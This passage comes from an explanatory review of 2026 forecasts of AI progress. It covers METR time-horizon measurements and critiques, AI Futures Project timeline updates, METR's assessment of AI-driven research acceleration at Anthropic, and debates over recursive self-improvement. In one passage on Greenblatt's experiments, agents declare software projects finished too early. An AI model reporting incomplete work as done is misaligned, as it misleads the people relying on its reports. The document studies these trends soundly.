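where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\alpha$ is the ability of the AI model, and the slope $\beta$ is the same for every model. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's curve is the special case in which $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls, and estimated it from the results of all 26 models on all 228 tasks.

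A second version lets each task have its own difficulty, so $f$ gives only the average for tasks of that length. It also allows tasks from the same family to be similar and repeated attempts at a task to tend to have the same outcome.

To test the two versions, they split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Both versions predicted more accurately than a METR-style curve with one slope for all models, on all 12 measures. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the paper does not reduce the uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon.

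The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the length of the task.

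This mostly does not explain away the fast growth of 2024, when the best models were crossing that range. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted $\alpha$, the models' estimated ability, without converting it into minutes, the result almost exactly matched METR's chart, with a correlation close to 1 after rescaling. METR had forced a straight line through the flat stretch, so its chart in effect plotted ability. The growth was real improvement on these tasks, but the labels in minutes were misleading for models of the GPT-4 period.

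This matters more for extrapolation, because nobody has measured $f$ for tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it stays straight. If it flattens again at some length, steady gains in ability would lengthen horizons very quickly in that range. If it gets steeper, horizons would stall while AI kept improving. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagreed about almost the same question, whether a project lasting several months needs skills that a week's work does not.

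TH1.1 could not settle that argument. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### How much the human times matter

METR's curve and the October paper both treat the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post from late November, drops that assumption. It carries three sources of uncertainty through to the final results: few people attempted each task, some of them failed, and METR estimated the times for some tasks because nobody completed them.

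| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |
| Count failed human attempts | 28% to 47% longer |

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change in the 131-day doubling time would shift the date of a one-month horizon, five doublings after Opus 4.5, by about two months. The factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the same rate. An error of that size would matter to anyone who cares exactly what a 12-hour horizon means, but it would not change the overall trend.

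Counting failed attempts raises time horizons, while METR's correction for noisy task lengths lowers them by around 30%. Taken at face value, the two adjustments roughly cancel, which is a reason not to make only one of them.

ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. These people would have finished faster than the average baseliner, so long tasks would look shorter than they are and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's. Witkin had earlier worried about the opposite error, in which specialists would save the most time on long tasks and true growth would be slower. Only METR has the records needed to determine which error is larger.

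### Why horizons grew faster, and why they might slow

The most common explanation for the faster doubling is still the expansion of reinforcement learning since 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising about twice as fast that year, so the speed-up is not limited to METR's tasks. Greenblatt adds that some of the 2025 growth came from letting agents use more computing power on each task, relative to what a person would cost.

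Both sources of growth have limits. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold within a year or so, but a company that already uses half cannot. The 80% horizons may already show the effect, since some readers of METR's chart see rapid growth up to o3 in April 2025 and roughly the older slope after it. Greenblatt expects growth in compute to start slowing within about three years, as chip manufacturers reach capacity or investors balk at the cost, and he thought the shortage of memory chips was an early sign.

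He nevertheless expected 2026 to be faster than 2025. He had seen signs of a large increase in training compute, mostly for pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text before any reinforcement learning. He also thought that better scaffolds would get more out of existing models and that AI had become useful enough to speed up some of the research.

Even if the faster growth was temporary, it would bring later milestones forward. Two years of doubling every three and a half months gives nearly seven doublings, compared with about three and a half at the old rate of one every seven months. Horizons would then be roughly ten times longer than the old trend implied, and would stay about two years ahead of it if growth returned to the old rate. Someone can therefore expect a slowdown and still have a much earlier timeline than they had in 2024.

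### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure in case the recent speed-up was real. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but one more doubling in the remaining ten months would have been enough to reach her median. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December, and her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from 12 takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is between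 TH1.1's two faster rates.

She also doubted that time horizons would remain meaningful at that length. An hour spent debugging one failing test is almost impossible to divide among people, because each step depends on the last. A month of programming is easy to divide, and a team might finish it sooner if someone wrote a plan. Projects that take years nearly always consist of smaller pieces, so few tasks may be year-long in the way that finding a bug is an hour long. A mathematician stuck on one hard conjecture is a possible exception.

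If that were completely true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project and assign work to the others, and they would all rely on written records instead of any one agent's memory. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from a shared understanding of the whole that a list of tasks can't capture. Splitting a six-month project into pieces that don't require that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than human teams do, and she thinks the approach could accomplish a lot in software.

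Cotra's argument also leads to the infinite horizon that the AI Futures Project relied on, and it adds a mechanism that the project's version lacked. It also undermines the measurement of long horizons. METR does not count a task as long if it could easily be divided into independent parts, so if most long projects are divisible, a suite of 200-hour tasks would have to consist of unusual ones. One of her colleagues at METR suggested rating tasks by the calendar time a large human team would need.

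### Software tasks that are easy to check

Some agents had already done projects far longer than 12 hours. Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run, almost entirely by itself. In the spring Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimated that as of 1 March the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that this horizon was around 20 times the one on METR's suite, whereas he had previously expected it to be four times as long.

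His explanation is that easy checking helps companies train an agent and also helps the agent while it works. The agent writes tests, improves the program until it passes, then extends the tests and repeats, so it can usually recover from a bad early decision. On other tasks, a company can check the answer during training but the agent cannot check it while working. Greenblatt thinks AI is much worse at these, with a smaller further drop on work that nobody can easily check. Most of METR's tasks are of the kind only the company can check, because a hidden program scores the result.

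He tried this himself on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One program came close to a large commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features in others. The code was poor, and the agents tended to declare the work finished too early.

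On an AI research problem that people had already worked on heavily, the same system made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. Greenblatt thinks most AI research at companies is more like this problem than like the two software projects, because the experiments are expensive or the choices need judgement. He also thinks AI systems' judgement is improving much more slowly than their ability to act as agents.

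A reply to Greenblatt on the Alignment Forum argues that he gives too much credit to training. Projects like the compiler are also easy to divide and delegate, and the commenter thinks this is the main reason agents can complete such long ones. If so, agents should do much worse on long tasks that a large team of newcomers could not divide among themselves. Greenblatt's experiments do not separate the two explanations, since his software projects were both easy to check and easy to divide. This matters for forecasting because more reinforcement learning would help with tasks that are easy to check, but not necessarily with tasks that are easy to divide.

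Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Before GPT-5, his estimate had been 25%. His median for a weaker milestone, when a leading company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to AI from 2020, was early 2031. Cotra's median for a similar milestone was early 2030.

His median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task is three and a half years after his median for the research milestone. But if the research milestone arrives before 2035, he expects AI of that level to follow in about 1.75 years. The medians are further apart because each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances accumulate and push the later median further out. The gap between two medians can therefore make a takeoff look twice as slow as the forecaster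 expects.

### The April update from the AI Futures Project

The *AI 2027* forecasters replaced their model in December 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised the new model's inputs on 2 April, switching to TH1.1 and adding Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

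Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. If a model with a measured horizon of hours is already this useful, a company could probably do without its programmers at a shorter horizon than he had thought.

Assuming constant doubling times shows roughly how much each change matters. The table starts from one hour in February 2026, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, and uses 2,000 working hours per year.

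| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | At 5.5 months each | At 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 12.6 | 69 months | 50 months |
| One year | 11.0 | 60 months | 44 months |

The faster doubling time alone brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement alone by nine. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In his model, later doublings are easier and AI helps with research, so the target is reached earlier than in the table and each change shifts the date less. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

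Opus 4.6 influenced Kokotajlo's date through its measured horizon and through his impression of what it could do. The horizon was the least precise on the chart, and no measurement supports the cut from three years to one. He and his co-authors also gave weight to evidence beyond the benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some company researchers they respected expected automated research even sooner than they did.

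Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. Because both milestones moved by a similar amount, the update was almost entirely a change in timelines. Kokotajlo assumed only a slightly faster takeoff than before.

### Why the August update added uplift and revenue

By August the authors had lost some confidence in time horizons as the main guide. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives two reasons. The first is that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In the December forecasts, Kokotajlo had required an 80% horizon of three years and Lifland one of 125 years, more than five doublings apart. The second is that people disagree so strongly about whether growth is superexponential that the same data can produce very different dates.

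Their preferred alternative was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

$$\text{months to go} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift $U_{\text{now}}$ of 2, a doubling time $D$ of 5 months, and an uplift $U_{\text{AC}}$ of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. These uplifts imply $\log_2 19$, or 4.25, doublings, which take 21 months and end in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

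| Input changed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift at the Automated Coder is 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The endpoint, once the weakest part of the time horizon method, now matters little. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months. Most of the uncertainty is in the starting point. The lowest figures, 1.04 and 1.2, come from METR's second developer trial, which METR thinks understated the benefit. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, and Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

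The doubling time is also based mostly on what employees report. In Anthropic's surveys, they reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4, a doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview. He then lengthened it to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. Uplift is closer than a time horizon to what the forecast tries to predict, but it is harder to measure, and the people who report it may want it to be high.

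The third method uses AI companies' revenue. Like the other two, it sets how much effective compute the model requires before an Automated Coder arrives. Revenue is easy to observe and reflects whether customers find AI useful, though it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly firms adopt new tools. Each author chose how much weight to give each method.

The authors were surprised that the three methods gave similar dates and found this mildly encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share one model of how quickly effective compute grows and the same people chose the inputs. It does show that the forecast no longer depends on a superexponential curve fitted to METR's chart.

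| Automated Coder, median | Before April | April 2026 | August 2026 (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown or new regulation would delay them.

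The August version also made the fastest takeoffs less likely, while moving its forecast for the Automated Coder slightly earlier. The previous version assumed that a company benefits from a better algorithm as soon as its researchers find it. In the new one, the company first has to train an AI model with the algorithm, which delays each turn of the feedback loop.

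## October to December 2026: evidence from inside the AI companies

The AI Futures Project's August forecast depended heavily on how much AI was already speeding up work at the leading companies, and its candidate figures for that speedup ranged from 1.04 to 4. In the autumn, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published some of their own. The figures from these records are more direct evidence than benchmark scores, but they don't agree.

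### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took eleven weeks, ending on 29 October, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

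They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR called this highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The earlier pace was already fast, since the growth rate of Epoch's own index had roughly doubled in 2024.

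When METR included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A simpler possibility is that Anthropic sped up and some other developers didn't.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this figure. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both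 its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

The 80% is therefore the judgement of people who saw the data and had no financial stake in the answer. That gives it some weight, but nobody else can test it. The company's incentives are hard to judge. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, said that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress helps with that. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

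According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR had seen no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.

METR did not think Anthropic had automated its research. It had tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before release, and METR (2026) called it a substantial step up from the previous public model on verifiable tasks. Much of that judgement came from one test with a numerical result, based on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

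A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looked back at the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Why doubled progress implies a much larger uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out what METR's estimate implies about individual researchers. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

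AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power, and AI researchers mostly speed up algorithmic progress. If each normally accounts for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms account for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

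Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes a standard formula in which the two matter equally:

$$F = K^{1/2} L^{1/2}$$

If compute for experiments ($K$) grows as before, making research effort ($F$) two to three times as large takes four to nine times as much research labour ($L$). Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, holding the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra estimates that after several months at that pace, the uplift needed today is around 10, but stresses that it could be much more or less. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, three times the average answer in its April survey.

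She interprets a tenfold uplift as giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Ten times as many staff would achieve much less, because people in a large team get in one another's way.

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, Whitfill and Wu's $\sigma$, is 1, but their two estimates were about 2.6 and about zero. If $\sigma$ is higher than 1, a smaller uplift would be enough to explain the faster progress. If it is well below 1, even a very large uplift might not be enough, in which case something other than AI labour would have to explain the progress. The match with the staff's own figure is reassuring, though developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI was helping them.

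Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting it requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Her naive extrapolation is that superintelligence will arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

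### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind had looked for the same effect in its own work a month earlier and reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

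Google's result makes it harder to treat Anthropic's pace as the pace of the field, though it doesn't refute METR's, since the companies may differ. However, Google assessed itself, and its position soon changed. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

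Part of the disagreement may come from what each company measures. OpenAI released results on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predict text from its own codebase after pretraining. According to METR's analysis, as reported in Techkoll's Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own index, the MCI, show no change in trend at that point.

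METR researchers hypothesized in early December that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to reach a result, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while prediction error barely changes. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly said that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the Epoch index and almost no change in prediction error. Progress in 2026 can therefore show a dramatic acceleration or none, depending on the measure.

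### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed the project's forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go without AI, even if it could replace those researchers with the best in the world. It is looser than the milestone of the same name in *AI 2027*, which required 30 times a human's speed.

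In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates in the group, with a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

They name METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change. They do not list the trend in time horizons among their methods, and METR's next horizon results came out ten days after the post.

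Their starting point is that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If 80% of a doubling is due to AI, counting on a log scale, the factor is

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74.$$

The same calculation converts METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 into about 1.2 to 2.4. The project estimates that a speed-up of 1.7 puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That figure also conflicted with the project's model, which was less than three months old. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4%.

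| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if AI progress accelerates on software alone | 2027 |
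| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method takes the many simulated futures from the August model and keeps only those that match METR's estimate. It gives the earliest date because the remaining runs usually have AI with good research taste already, about equal to a median researcher's in September 2026, and because they include further speed-up as automation continues. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the runs that met this condition had slower growth.

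This filtering treats METR's guess as if it were a measurement. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. The paper mostly attributes the mismatch to the model but could not settle which part of it had failed. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3, and a speed-up of 1.2 due to AI is much less surprising under the August forecast.

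The similarity of the dates is also weaker evidence than it looks in the table, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic and its staff have reported about their own work. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff are too enthusiastic, most of the dates are too early. But most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which by itself would make their dates too late.

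### Davidson's three stages

Tom Davidson, whose model appears in the table, was less convinced than the project about what happens next. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) made a strong update towards the conclusion that full automation of AI research is close, and a moderate one towards the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even with a fixed supply of chips.

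For the first, he reasons that AI is better at research than he had realised, so it has less far to go, and that it is also improving faster. For the second, he splits the feedback loop into stages and considers what he can learn about each from the assessment.

The loop begins with a more capable model, which provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise on the Epoch index seems to have led to a large rise in quality-adjusted research labour.

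The next link is from labour to total research effort, where a shortage of compute for experiments would appear. Labour has grown faster while compute has not, and progress has still roughly doubled. That counts against the strictest view, held by some economists, that the scarcer input sets the pace ($\sigma$ near zero). It doesn't exclude a shortage that begins to matter later, the version Davidson always found most plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, so researchers couldn't discover them without more compute. Davidson's view on this link has changed only slightly.

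Finally, more research effort has to produce a more capable model. Some of the recent speed-up happened because progress was easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning, and Davidson takes this as slight evidence that a given amount of effort produces more progress than he had thought. Doubts about METR's 80% figure lead to the same conclusion. If AI's labour did not cause the faster progress, then the same effort must have produced more, so a sceptic about the first link has to become more optimistic about this one.

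The link that gained the most support is the least useful for predicting an explosion. In Kwa's model, raising the share of research tasks that AI does from 50% to 90% multiplies labour by five. Once the share reaches 100%, that source of growth runs out, and further gains have to come from more or better copies of the AI. Rapid growth in uplift before full automation is therefore good evidence about when AI will reach it, but rather poor evidence about the pace afterwards.

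Davidson concluded that an explosion "still could go either way" and was less bullish than the AI Futures Project. But even without accelerating progress, he expects full automation to make AI improve two to three times faster, and he thinks people could not handle that.

### METR's TH2 tasks

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues replaced the task suite, whose measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. Newsroom America reports that the new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. METR still measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, but for tasks this long it has to rely on estimates of that time.

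The time horizon doubled every 3.6 months on the new measurements, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, and the interval gives a range from about fivefold to fiftyfold. The central figure, about 110 days, falls between the two faster doubling times that METR had found with TH1.1, 89 days and 131 days.

A naive extrapolation reaches 200 hours, a little over a working month, in July 2027. Kwa and colleagues had expected a one-month horizon in mid-2029. Counting back from July at 3.6 months per doubling puts the trend line between 40 and 50 hours when METR published, about the level at which David Rein had said METR would become much more concerned. From the same starting point, the ends of the interval reach 200 hours in April and October 2027.

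Errors in METR's estimates of task length matter more here than they did for the record since 2019, because a year at 3.6 months per doubling contains only 3.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two compared with the shorter ones, one of those doublings would be spurious and the true doubling time would be a little over five months, just outside the interval. METR's researchers have often been wrong by a factor of two when estimating single tasks, although errors in both directions partly cancel.

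The new trend also gives a rough check on the assessment of Anthropic. If all developers had doubled their pace since late 2025 and horizons had tracked the Epoch index, the doubling time would have dropped from 131 days to about 65 (2.1 months), the very bottom of METR's interval. So the horizons of public models don't show a general doubling of the pace, but they can't rule one out at Anthropic, whose best models reach the public late or not at all.

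Models did worse on tasks that required more compute. That weakens the case for a low success threshold, which assumes that failed attempts use little compute. If each attempt uses a large share of a company's chips, one failure may waste compute worth more than the time a researcher would have spent on the task.

METR had also added tasks that no program can score, including the tests of evaluation design and philosophical argument on which models did badly. METR designs evaluations itself, so the people scoring the models' designs knew what a good one looks like. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticises how people interpret benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two tests can show that AI is behind on judgement, but a forecast depends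 more on how fast it is catching up, and measuring that trend takes many more tasks.

### What OpenAI's staff hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published two days before METR's update, measures how often the company's agents complete research tasks that its staff give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished an estimated 23% without help in March and 46% in October.

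The average covers tasks with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so light use doesn't explain the failures.

METR's logistic curve can convert the two percentages into a growth rate. Going from 23% to 46% raises the log odds by about 1.05. With the slope METR's models usually have, that equals 1.8 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or about one every four months. This is close to the trend on METR's own tasks, and the data come from work not designed as a test. The calculation assumes that staff handed over the same mix of tasks in October as in March.

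### Naam's case that the charts are wrong

The writer Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares the time horizons that forecasters' trends imply with the ones companies observe in their own work, both at 80% success. The observed horizons come from OpenAI's figures and the model card (a technical summary) that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon.

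Each ratio is the prediction divided by what the company observed. METR's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so forecasters used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate newer models' horizons. They had estimated the relationship between models' scores and their METR horizons, and used it to convert a newer model's score into hours. Naam does this for models matched to those in the companies' data and for the frontier as of 1 September. He also uses the horizon from the original *AI 2027* scenario.

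| Prediction, at 80% success | Times OpenAI's horizon | Times Google's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index converted to a METR horizon, matched models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Epoch index converted, frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row implies observed horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI (26.7 hours divided by 133) and 9 minutes at Google (26.7 hours divided by 177). Naam adds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the converted trend or *AI 2027* predicted. He doesn't blame METR for this. He argues that evaluators had to use tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which selects for tidy work.

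If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would equal about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, forecasts from METR's trend would be about a year and a half too early. The larger ratios also partly reflect the difference between the best model anywhere and the models in the companies' data, which makes the frontier prediction about four times the matched one.

Anthropic may be far ahead, which could explain why the frontier ratio is so large. But that wouldn't affect the matched ratio, which compares OpenAI's results with what the trend predicts for OpenAI's own kind of model.

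Another objection is that real requests can be impossible, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work, while METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite. Even a few impossible tasks greatly shorten an 80% horizon. The table starts with the 80% horizon of roughly 6.6 hours that the trend predicts for OpenAI's models, assumes METR's usual fivefold gap between its 50% and 80% horizons, and adds a share of tasks that no agent can do.

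| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon | Success on a three-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 hours | 89% |
| 10% | 3 hours | 80% |
| 15% | 1 hour 20 minutes | 75% |
| 19% | 12 minutes | 72% |
| What OpenAI observed | 12 minutes | 46% |

If 19% of the requests were impossible, the whole 33-fold gap would appear even if METR's trend were exactly right about the rest. So the 80% ratio is fragile, and Naam's headline figures depend on it. But the last column shows that impossible tasks can't fully explain the gap, because agents with the predicted ability should still complete 72% of three-hour tasks, and OpenAI's completed 46% of tasks in that range.

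The 50% horizon is a steadier measure. A curve through OpenAI's two figures, 12 minutes at 80% and about three hours at 46%, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. The trend predicts about 33 hours, roughly 15 times as long. That gap is less than half of Naam's ratio but still very large.

Most of the remaining gap may exist because the two sets of numbers are based on different people's time. METR times skilled people who have never seen the project, whereas a two-hour task at OpenAI presumably takes two hours for someone who works there. A 15-fold gap is within the 5- to 18-fold range that METR found between newcomers and maintainers on its own code. That range comes from only five issues, so it shows only that both sets of numbers could be right. Naam would still be right to object to anyone who reads a 33-hour horizon as 33 hours of an OpenAI researcher's work.

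His claim that the gap is growing is harder to judge, because staff may also change which tasks they give the agents. As agents improve, staff may give them harder tasks of the same length, and the success rate then rises more slowly than the agents' ability. In OpenAI's figures, success rates differ enough between types of task that the mix can greatly affect the overall rate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring fell to a quarter, it would be under 39%, even if the agents had not changed. The success rate can also overstate the agents' ability if staff keep back the jobs they expect to go badly.

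The choice between 80% and 50% success thresholds also affects how fast time horizons appear to grow. OpenAI's success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which fits METR's pace, but its 80% horizon seems to have risen slowly. This can happen if agents get better at long tasks but still fail some short ones. METR also found that a few failures on tasks under 15 minutes halved Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon.

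Using the Epoch index as a stand-in is the weakest part of the derivation. The index pools many benchmarks, and the relation between its scores and METR's horizons comes from models whose horizons METR could measure. Beyond 16 hours the conversion is an extrapolation, so Naam is partly testing forecasters' arithmetic rather than METR's data. The test is still fair as a criticism of people who publish such conversions. The matched prediction of under seven hours is more reliable than the 26.7 hours for the frontier, though a model with that shorter 80% horizon probably has a 50% horizon well past METR's old limit.

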